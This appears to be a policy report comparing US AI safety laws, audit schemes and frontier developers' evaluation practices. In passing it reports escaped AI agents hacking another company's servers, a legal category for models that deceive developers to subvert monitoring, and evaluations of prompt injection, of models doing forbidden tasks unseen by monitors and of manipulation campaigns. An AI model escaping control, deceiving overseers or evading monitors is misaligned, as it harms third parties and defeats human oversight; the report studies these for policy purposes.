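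The amended RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), has the same ten headings as California's law, including one on standards. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each, whereas California requires only a description of the developer's approach. As in California, the clause on federal rules covers only incident reporting. The amendments dropped an earlier requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

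| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care; don't release a model that poses an "unreasonable risk" | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a detailed framework and follow it |
| What officials compare conduct with | Other developers' protocols, best practices, federal and state guidance | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework |
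| Outside evaluators | Compulsory annual audit | Disclose how far they were involved | Disclose how far they were involved |
| State power to add detail | Yearly guidance and binding audit rules | None over the content of frameworks | Rules to implement the Act, including further reporting |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

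New York's regulator has more power to add detail than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the Act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could use this power to issue a template for frameworks, though the Act does not clearly authorise it to prescribe a test.

### How a disclosure law could standardise methods

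The required headings probably have the weakest influence. A company without outside evaluators must still describe its approach to using third parties. It may find hiring an evaluator easier than explaining to customers and journalists why it has none.

Publication also lets anyone compare the frameworks and notice when one omits a study that all the others include. The heading on standards adds to the pressure to include it, because the leading companies' frameworks are the obvious guide to "industry-consensus best practices", much as their conduct is to the EU code's "state of the art". Once most of these frameworks describe a study, it becomes part of the consensus that each company has to address in its next framework. Frameworks themselves became compulsory in much the same way. The legislative findings in both Acts describe publishing them as "an industry best practice" that the major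 developers had already established voluntarily.

Liability for departing from its own framework can tie a company to an old method, but only until it changes the framework. Suppose a company promises to run a particular benchmark before every release, and its researchers then develop a better one. If they switch before the company changes its framework, the company has broken the law. But the company can change the framework without anyone's permission. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which is much easier than proving to the FAA that a method is equivalent.

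Promising less also reduces a company's legal risk. A company that runs nineteen of the twenty tests it promised has broken its framework, even though it ran more tests than a company that complied by promising two and running both. The law therefore encourages companies to use the same headings but gives them a reason to keep the text under those headings vague. Vague text is harder to enforce, and it also leaves researchers free to change their methods.

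### The first eleven months of SB 53

The first public dispute was about vague wording. In February 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. According to *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), published on the website Intelligibberish, the company argued that its framework required extra safeguards only for models with a kind of autonomy that its tests had not found in this one, and conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that OpenAI should have admitted departing from its plan or updated it before the release. Because the dispute was over what OpenAI had promised, the company could win it without showing that the model was safe.

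In July, OpenAI's escaped agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why the attack wasn't covered. Most of its categories require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

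California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites in its caption the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both far older than SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because unfair competition law can incorporate breaches of other statutes. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. SB 1047 would have allowed a similar accusation. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published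 detailed reports.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. In November, four advocacy groups also asked for an injunction, in a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on unfair competition law because only the Attorney General can recover penalties under SB 53. If either suit succeeds, the judge will have to say what adequate containment or monitoring involves. The order would bind only the defendants, but other developers would have an obvious reason to follow it. The suits could therefore produce more detailed method requirements than SB 53 contains.

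Regulators' reports offer less information. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing annual summaries of incidents until January 2027, and the New York office does not have to until a year later. Neither office has to compare companies' evaluations in its reports.

### Whether these laws avoid drift

The Reason Foundation argues that SB 53 leaves room for experiment because it relies on disclosure and incident reports instead of rigid technical requirements, which suits a field without agreed standards. The law's text supports this, since a developer with an unusual test needs nobody's approval and doesn't have to prove the test equivalent to another. On paper, neither SB 53 nor New York's Act has the unequal burden of proof that drift requires. The foundation does worry that reporting will become a formality. Large developers must by default send the state a summary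 of any assessment of internal risks every three months, and the foundation fears that companies will file these summaries even when nothing has changed.

However, SB 53 avoids the difficulty of proving that a model is safe mainly by not requiring proof. It is a management rule with a duty to publish, and a developer can comply with it while releasing a dangerous model, if the developer is honest and its framework permits the release. The legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care", but the Act doesn't create a duty to do so. The penalties are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, but only if the violation caused harm or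 an imminent threat to public safety.

The freedom may also be temporary. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies and treats the level of detail required in frameworks as something California has yet to decide. In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, proposed a further bill in May 2026. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) would require the state's AI office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to consider industry best practices when writing these standards. If the bill became law, the word "unreasonable" would return, and the office could interpret it using the methods that companies had described in their own frameworks.

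## Safe harbours and private auditors in United States AI law

SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalise a developer for breaking its own safety rules but don't reward it for adopting anyone else's. Some other American laws protect a company that follows a framework named in the statute. Legislators have also begun to give private auditors part of the job of judging safety. Under both arrangements, companies are still legally free to choose their own methods, but they may have good reasons not to.

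### How a safe harbour works

A legislature usually starts with an open duty, such as a duty to take reasonable care. Companies complain that they can't tell what a court will consider reasonable, so the legislature names a framework. It gives any company that follows the framework either a defence, which defeats the claim, or a *rebuttable presumption*, which means the court assumes the company was careful unless the other side shows otherwise. Lawyers then recommend the framework, because it is much easier to check that a client has followed a document than to predict what a jury will think of the client's engineering.

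A small example with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose that a company uses a method listed in the framework and has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $500 million of damage to other people. After an accident, a court would hold the company liable half the time without the safe harbour, but only a tenth of the time with it. The company's expected liability per year is the chance of an accident, times the chance of being held liable, times the damage:

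Without protection: 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 million = $5 million

With protection: 0.02 × 0.1 × $500 million = $1 million

Now suppose that an unlisted method costs the same to use but brings no protection. It reduces the company's expected liability only if

*p* × 0.5 × $500 million < $1 million

where *p* is the yearly chance of an accident under the new method. So *p* must be below 0.4%, and the new method has to prevent at least four accidents in five before it is the cheaper choice. A method that prevented half of them would save the public $5 million of expected damage a year, but it would raise the company's expected liability from $1 million to $2.5 million.

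This exaggerates the effect, because a company also loses customers and equipment in an accident, whatever a court decides. If those losses come to $200 million, the company's expected loss is 0.02 × ($200 million + $50 million), or $5 million a year, with the listed method and *p* × ($200 million + $250 million) with the unlisted one. The unlisted method is then cheaper only if it brings the chance of an accident below about 1.1%, a cut of roughly 44%. A company with a lot of its own to lose therefore has more reason to choose the safer method, but it would still reject one that made accidents 40% less likely.

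The company can also follow the framework while using the new method, which keeps the protection but means paying for both. The added cost depends on how specific the framework is. If the framework lists expensive tests, the company has to run them alongside its own, but if it requires only a sensible process, the new method may fit within that process.

### Colorado and Texas

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 followed this pattern. It required companies that use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), they could show that care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. LawFuel's summary also mentions ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

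Nobody used the provision, because the 2024 Act never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, which starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the new law drops the duty of care, the compulsory risk programme and the defences. There is therefore no evidence from Colorado on whether companies would have settled on the named frameworks.

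The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 took effect in January 2026. According to DLA Piper (2025), it gives a defence to a company that substantially complies with "the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the main framework, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework. When NIST updates the profile, a company relying on it for the defence has to comply with the new version, even though Texas legislators haven't voted on the change.

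Lawyers disagree about whether complying with a framework is enough to qualify for the defence. DLA Piper treats compliance as a safe harbour by itself, and Greenberg Traurig also lists it separately. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes a narrower defence for a company that discovers a violation itself, for example through testing, and also substantially complies with a framework. The practical advice is much the same either way. A practitioner quoted in SecureWorld's *Texas Passes Most Comprehensive AI Governance Bill* told companies to "align with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework" and be ready to show regulators their work.

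Both states' laws mostly concern ordinary harms rather than catastrophes. Texas, for instance, prohibits intentional discrimination and some uses of deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *New AI Risk Guardrails for Companies Emerging With Texas Law* (2026). Texas's penalties are small by a frontier developer's standards. Greenberg Traurig puts them at $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't cure.

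The named frameworks are also management rules, not tests. A company that follows the NIST framework must identify, measure and manage its risks, but it can use almost any evaluation. In the example above, a company that switched to a better test would keep its protection. These laws give companies a reason to adopt similar processes and paperwork, but put little pressure on their choice of test. A safe harbour for passing a listed test of dangerous capabilities would push companies to use that test.

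### What an auditor can check

An auditor's verdict is useful to outsiders only if another competent auditor would probably reach the same one. Otherwise a pass may mean only that the company found a lenient auditor. Auditors also have to defend their conclusions to clients who fail, and perhaps to a court if a model that passed later causes harm. They therefore need criteria that different auditors would apply in the same way.

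*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), separates two questions that an auditor might answer. *Compliance assurance* asks whether a developer follows its published safety framework, and *adequacy assurance* asks whether the framework is good enough. Auditors will usually agree on whether a company ran the tests it promised, but they can honestly disagree about whether those tests were enough, because they cannot observe the probability of a catastrophe. If they have to give consistent verdicts anyway, the obvious solution is to agree on a list of studies that a careful developer would have run, which they can do without any instruction from a legislature.

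Companies also want lists of specific requirements. When California considered certifying AI models in 2025, the state's Chamber of Commerce wrote a letter complaining about the lack of "objective criteria" and asking what might replace phrases such as "acceptable mitigation of risk". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) quotes the letter. Another trade group, TechNet, preferred to build on established standards bodies such as ISO.

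### SB 813 and its successors

The first version of SB 813 combined private certification with a very strong safe harbour. California's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would have followed a plan it wrote, which the Attorney General could accept or reject but not modify. If a certified model injured someone, certification would have been a defence to the claim unless the misconduct was intentional. In the example above, a certified developer's chance of liability would fall almost to zero, and no uncertified method could match that. But a developer with an unusual method would have needed to persuade only one certifier.

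The committee warned in its analysis that certifiers competing for business could lower their standards in a "race to the bottom", and that developers could do just enough to keep their certificates. The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. CalMatters' *SB 813*, which collects the successive official summaries, shows that legislators later dropped the presumption. They also dropped a provision in one version that would have had a state commission develop standards for how auditors assess models.

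The governor signed the reduced bill on 9 September 2026. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* page requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant for designation must list the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. Developers do not have to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the new scheme is relevant but "not conclusive".

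That last clause is a very weak safe harbour. Suppose it lowers the chance of liability from 50% to 45%. On liability alone, an unlisted method would then have to be just over 10% safer to be worth choosing, compared with 80% in the original example. The agency might have more influence through its designation criteria. Under the Act, it must align them, as far as practicable, with existing audit standards to promote "consistency, comparability, and reliability", which would put a verifier at a disadvantage if its methods were unlike any other verifier's.

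Except for Illinois, with its compulsory audits, the other states that have taken up the idea have been equally cautious. Virginia passed a law in April 2026 ordering a study of it, according to Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes independent verification and sponsored SB 813. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot in which, Fathom says, verifiers would check products against standards set by the state.

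### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a compulsory version in Congress. Their *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, to hire a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an outcome standard, and it is especially hard to measure because the verifier must also estimate the benefits.

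Verifiers would propose their own methods when they applied for a licence. They would get one only if a new official in the Department of Commerce, the Under Secretary for AI Security, found every element of their plan adequate. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for all assessments. If new technology made a verifier's methods obsolete, the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence, which should discourage verifiers from keeping an old test for convenience. But a verifier could also lose its licence for departing from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work, so it would have reason to get a new method approved before using it.

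Two less prominent provisions could give particular methods official status. The first protects verifiers from lawsuits unless someone proves that a verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A verifier that acted consistently with its legal obligations and with the Under Secretary's "regulations, guidelines, or recommendations" could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Using a recommended test would therefore help a verifier qualify for a safe harbour, though the extra protection would be small because wilful misconduct is already very hard to prove.

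The second provision covers emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but would first have to apply any methods the Secretary had published that were relevant to that finding. A sensible developer would probably run those methods before every release to learn how its model performs on them, even though the bill doesn't require it to.

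The bill's prospects are uncertain. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* page listed the bill as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That month, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January.

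### Assurance levels and insurers' standards

Auditors could also be consistent about how thoroughly they investigate while varying the tests they use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely on that information less and examine the whole organisation, and at the fourth they can rule out significant deception by the company. The researchers recommend the first level, which they call the peak of current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

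These levels don't correspond to particular benchmarks. The proposal calls for a standardised process in which auditors choose the methods and can set their own metrics rather than accept the company's. This protects the auditor's freedom more than the developer's, because a company could present evidence from a new method and the auditor could still measure something else.

Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise", but some of their remedies might contribute to that. They want an accreditation programme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They also want safe harbours for auditors and safety researchers, conditional on auditors' compliance with "established best practices". An auditor who tried a new method would have to consider whether it counted as established. Some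 control of this kind is probably worth having, because without it unqualified auditors could sell reassurance, but it favours familiar methods.

Insurers also want criteria for deciding whom to cover and at what price. The AI Underwriting Company, two of whose people contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, writes, publishes and revises its own standard for AI agents, called AIUC-1. A client with a different method would have to persuade the insurer that the method reduced losses.

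Insurers may be able to price by results for ordinary harms, such as a customer service agent that leaks data. They see many such claims, so they can eventually find out which clients have fewer and charge them less, even if those clients use unusual methods. Catastrophes leave no comparable record, so an insurer that covered one would have to base the price on what the company does, and a checklist is an obvious way to compare clients. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments require frontier companies to carry explicit AI cover before they win public contracts. A company that wanted those contracts would then have to meet an insurer's criteria, even though no statute had adopted them.

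### Federal standards with government examiners

ARI objects to leaving so much to private bodies. It wants a federal regulator to write minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle, using evidence from industry, government and independent researchers. Government examiners would check developers from the start. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must begin this work because no private market for it exists yet. Private verifiers might later take over part of the compliance work, once the government certified that enough capable ones existed, but the government would always decide whether a framework was adequate.

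A developer could still propose its own method, but its framework would have to explain how it evaluates each risk and "why those techniques are sufficient". Following the rules would give the developer no immunity or presumption of care, so the incentive in the worked example would disappear. ARI would also deny liability protection to verifiers once the system depended on their work.

But the standards could narrow the choice. If one developer demonstrates a stronger safety measure, the regulator can add it to the next set of minimum requirements, and competitors may then have to match it. ARI also wants a rule that standards never fall below the level already set. It accepts that technical requirements may change as the science improves, as long as the public's margin of safety doesn't shrink. However, nobody can measure that margin directly. A developer that wanted to replace a required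 test would have to show that its new method was at least as protective, which is much the same burden that aviation regulators place on anyone who departs from DO-178C.

The schemes differ in who controls the criteria:

| Scheme | Who writes the criteria | Who may change them | Can a developer propose its own method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas's defence | NIST or another recognised body | The same body | Yes, within the framework |
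| SB 813, first version | Each certifier, in a plan the Attorney General accepts | The certifier; the Attorney General could not modify the plan | Yes, if a certifier accepts it |
| SB 813, as signed | The state for designation, each verifier for its audits | The state and the verifier, respectively | Yes, and it can decline the audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Verifiers, subject to federal minimum requirements | Verifiers and the Under Secretary | Yes, subject to the federal minimum and the verifier's judgement |
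| Brundage and colleagues | Auditors, within a standardised process | Auditors, under an oversight body | Yes, but the auditor may use other metrics |
| Insurers' standards such as AIUC-1 | The insurer | The insurer | Only if the insurer agrees |
| ARI | A federal regulator | The regulator, on a fixed cycle | Yes, with reasons, if it meets the minimum |

### Would competing verifiers use different methods?

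Supporters of private verification think competition would keep methods from becoming outdated. In June, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who helped develop the model, defended an earlier draft of the federal bill in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She argued that simply funding the government to run the tests wouldn't work because "the tests don't exist yet". Instead, the government would decide how much risk was acceptable, and private verifiers would attract the money and talent to work out how to measure it. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) similarly described private verifiers as more agile than a federal regulator. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping today's technical standards out of the statute.

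This argument is reasonable for the early years. If four verifiers each proposed a different way to test for loss of control, the government could license all four and learn from the comparison. A developer whose verifier rejected a new method could take the method to another verifier, which isn't possible with a single regulator.

The market would be very small, however. Fathom told the California committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify as certifiers under the first version of SB 813, and only a few developers would meet the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold. An official who had approved one verifier's plan would naturally compare the next with it. The federal minimum requirements would apply to all verifiers, and the bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. ARI's plan goes further by triggering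 a review whenever two examiners' assessments differ markedly. Verifiers could most easily avoid such differences by using the same tests.

Even King's argument partly suggests convergence on particular methods. He wants CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, to supply "shared, respected methods" for government and industry. He would also have the Act cover models that score highly on benchmarks designated by the Department of Commerce, which would make named evaluations part of the system. He is probably right that developers will avoid verifiers that are slow, incompetent or expensive, but new methods are often slow and expensive at first.

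Competition between verifiers would also make it hard for officials to avoid limiting methods. Suppose one verifier passes a model after a novel study, and its rivals would have required a longer, more familiar one. The first verifier may have found a better method, or it may be selling an easy pass. Officials can't check which is true because they can't observe the risk itself, so they have to prevent a race to the bottom by setting common minimum requirements for the tests, as the FRONTIER Act would. Those requirements will have to be more detailed the less officials trust the verifiers, which will leave fewer differences between verifiers.

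No federal licensing scheme exists yet to show which tendency would be stronger. California may provide the first evidence, because each designated verifier must send the state a yearly summary of its standards and methods. The first summaries are due no sooner than twelve months after designation, so they may not appear until 2029.

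## What frontier developers do when no law names the test

Frontier developers were already testing their models for much the same dangerous capabilities before any of these laws applied to them. This supports a rival explanation for their similar methods. Perhaps researchers have found only a few good tests, and companies would use them whatever the law required.

The two explanations predict different behaviour. If science limits which methods companies use, they would settle on similar ones without legal pressure and drop a test once it was no longer informative. If law is what limits them, they would change their practice when a code or statute listed something new, and keep running a listed test after it had stopped being informative.

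### What twelve safety policies have in common

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in September 2023. Sixteen promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had done so. All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds and nine give a timetable for evaluations, but only seven commit to eliciting a model's full capabilities.

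The policies also overlap in the risks they cover. These counts come from METR's list, and the last column shows which risks every signatory of the EU code must consider:

| Risk | Policies that cover it, out of 12 | Compulsory under the EU code? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, alone or with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones | 11 | Yes |
| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | 6 | Not as a separate risk |
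| Loss of control or misalignment | 3 | Yes |
| Manipulation | 2 | Yes |

Five months after the code appeared, more of the companies' policies covered AI research than manipulation. This suggests that the code did not determine which risks the companies covered, though some of the policies were older than the code, and a company can keep its European commitments in a separate document.

The timing is better evidence. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, all of which set capability thresholds for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The companies also planned to elicit their models' full capabilities and to test them during training, before release and after release. The EU's duties for these models did not apply until a year later, and SB 53 took effect later still, so neither law can have been the origin of these practices.

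That doesn't prove each company arrived at them by following the science. METR itself introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and companies that take up one organisation's idea will produce similar documents even if other approaches would work just as well. Companies also made the Seoul promises to governments while legislators in several places were considering rules, so they may have been anticipating law.

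Developers agree less on how to measure the risks. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because it wants flexibility while risk assessment is still immature.

### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for its new flagship models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for its new flagship on 3 September. The table below combines tests and findings from the two cards with thresholds from the OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies that METR compared.

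| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Two thresholds; human-run and automated tests, including RNA design and predicting how virus shells package genetic material | Two thresholds; tests of whether the model refuses adversarial requests | A threshold for help to attackers with low to medium resources | Thresholds based on how much a model helps less capable attackers (all three) |
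| Cyber | ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym | A threshold for finding and exploiting unknown flaws without step-by-step guidance; tests of refusal | A cyber threshold | Interest in whether a model can exploit software flaws (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| AI research | CoBench, a capability index, measures of research speed-up, outside testing by METR | A self-improvement category with its own thresholds | A threshold for machine learning research | The risk itself (all three) |

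Anthropic and OpenAI set nearly the same thresholds for biology. Anthropic's lower threshold is the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. OpenAI's is the ability to meaningfully help "novice" actors, defined as people with a basic relevant technical background, create known threats. Both companies have a higher threshold for novel weapons.

The tests used for these thresholds have been changing, and so far the shared threshold has not tied Anthropic to a fixed set. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, METR mentions trials of how much the model helped novices, automation of pathogen acquisition work, and a public benchmark called LAB-Bench. The RNA and virus-shell tests in the September 2026 card assess the higher threshold, which matters more now that Anthropic's models have passed the lower one.

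The two cards also share some tests that are not in the table. Both companies report results on an external test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Both also measure how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, and whether it can carry out forbidden tasks without a monitor noticing. No law requires these tests by name. The companies had a practical reason to develop them, because they rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

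OpenAI has also dropped tests for scientific reasons. It retired two older evaluations of prompt injection because recent models scored so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguished between them. Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks in another internal test, which measures whether users can override higher-priority instructions, so OpenAI may retire that test next. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. By comparison, aviation's software standard once went 19 years without a new version.

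Even without a regulator watching, companies could end up using the same tests if only a few can still distinguish between models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Biology has a similar problem. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

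### Signs of compliance

Anthropic now keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary policy to document how it meets its obligations under regimes including SB 53 and the EU code. Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself, but as part of this framework it also engages external evaluators and uses their findings in its decisions on "systemic risk areas", the EU's term. This looks like an effect of the code, which requires external evaluation, though the code may have formalised an existing habit. Outside groups were testing Anthropic's models in 2025, before the Commission could enforce the rules.

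The manipulation test is stronger evidence of legal influence. In the version that METR compared, Anthropic's voluntary policy covered weapons, cyber operations and AI research, but not manipulation. The September card includes a manipulation result measured against a "Tier 2" threshold, and "tier" is the code's term. Anthropic ran simulated influence campaigns using a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards, and the model scored within the Tier 2 range. The company called the result inconclusive because the test appears to be saturated and its targets were simulated people.

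OpenAI retired its saturated prompt injection tests, but Anthropic still reported this one. The code could explain the difference, since a signatory must judge manipulation against its tiers before releasing a model, and so could a shortage of alternatives. A campaign aimed at real people would be a better test, but it would be expensive and raise ethical problems.

Templates could have a wider effect, because they reach companies that have not yet written a policy. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model policy that any company may copy freely. It draws mainly on the EU code, and also on METR's comparison of existing policies. In the November 2025 version, METR added SB 53 as a source and included a key showing which passages come from which law and which come from neither. That version also has a section on risk reports for models used inside the company,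 a subject SB 53 covers.

METR, which helped invent these policies, does not believe that its example is state-of-the-art, that it reduces risks to acceptable levels, or that it represents what METR would recommend "absent regulatory requirements". The law shaped the document METR is offering companies, and METR would not have written it otherwise.

The template also contains figures that could become defaults. In the August version, METR sketched a cyber threshold that a model reaches when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR noted that the code does not prescribe this threshold and invited developers to use others. In the November version, a company would run lighter tests each time a model's effective computing power doubles, and a blank space is left for the company to justify its choice. A company in a hurry might well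 keep the doubling and write the justification afterwards. Similarity between two policies would not show whether any developer has done so, because METR took part of the template from companies' existing policies.

Outside graders can extend the code's influence. The Future of Life Institute has graded companies against Appendix 3, the part of the code on how to run evaluations. A grade has no legal effect, but graders can hold a company to the code's criteria even if it never signed the code. In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of how its practice matches the code. The account is weak evidence that the code changed OpenAI's practice, because a company could write the same account by describing what it already did in the code's terms.

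By late 2026 it had become harder to see what companies would do without law. OpenAI first published its safety framework voluntarily, in December 2023. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. It then encrypted copies of the model, monitored the model's use of tools and paused internal work that did not meet the new safeguards. No legislator chose the "Critical" threshold, but since January SB 53 has required OpenAI to follow its own framework, so the company would have had a legal reason to act even if it no longer cared about the policy.

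The evidence therefore shows that capability thresholds and the main risk areas came before the legal duties, but not whether companies would now abandon them if the duties disappeared. It also doesn't settle whether there is drift in the strict sense. That question would be easier to settle if a developer replaced a common test with a better one and reported how regulators, graders and auditors responded. The manipulation test suggests that law can add a subject to a company's evaluations, but even in that case the code didn't specify which test to use.

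### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a common measure that no law required. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare models by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wants companies to promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until they understand what their models are doing and have better tools to monitor them.

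Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November and suggested that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But they did not specify where that limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

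A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose that a passage has four tokens, and that the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

(ln 2 + ln 4 + ln 2 + ln 4) / 4 ≈ 1.04

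The perplexity is *e* to that power, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0, so lower is better.

OpenAI's published figures are log-perplexities. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises them as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the third model. This gain compounds, so over a passage of 100 tokens the third model would give the correct text a probability about ten billion (*e*²³) times higher than GPT-3.5 would.

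The measure could give useful warning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but about five months at the new one.

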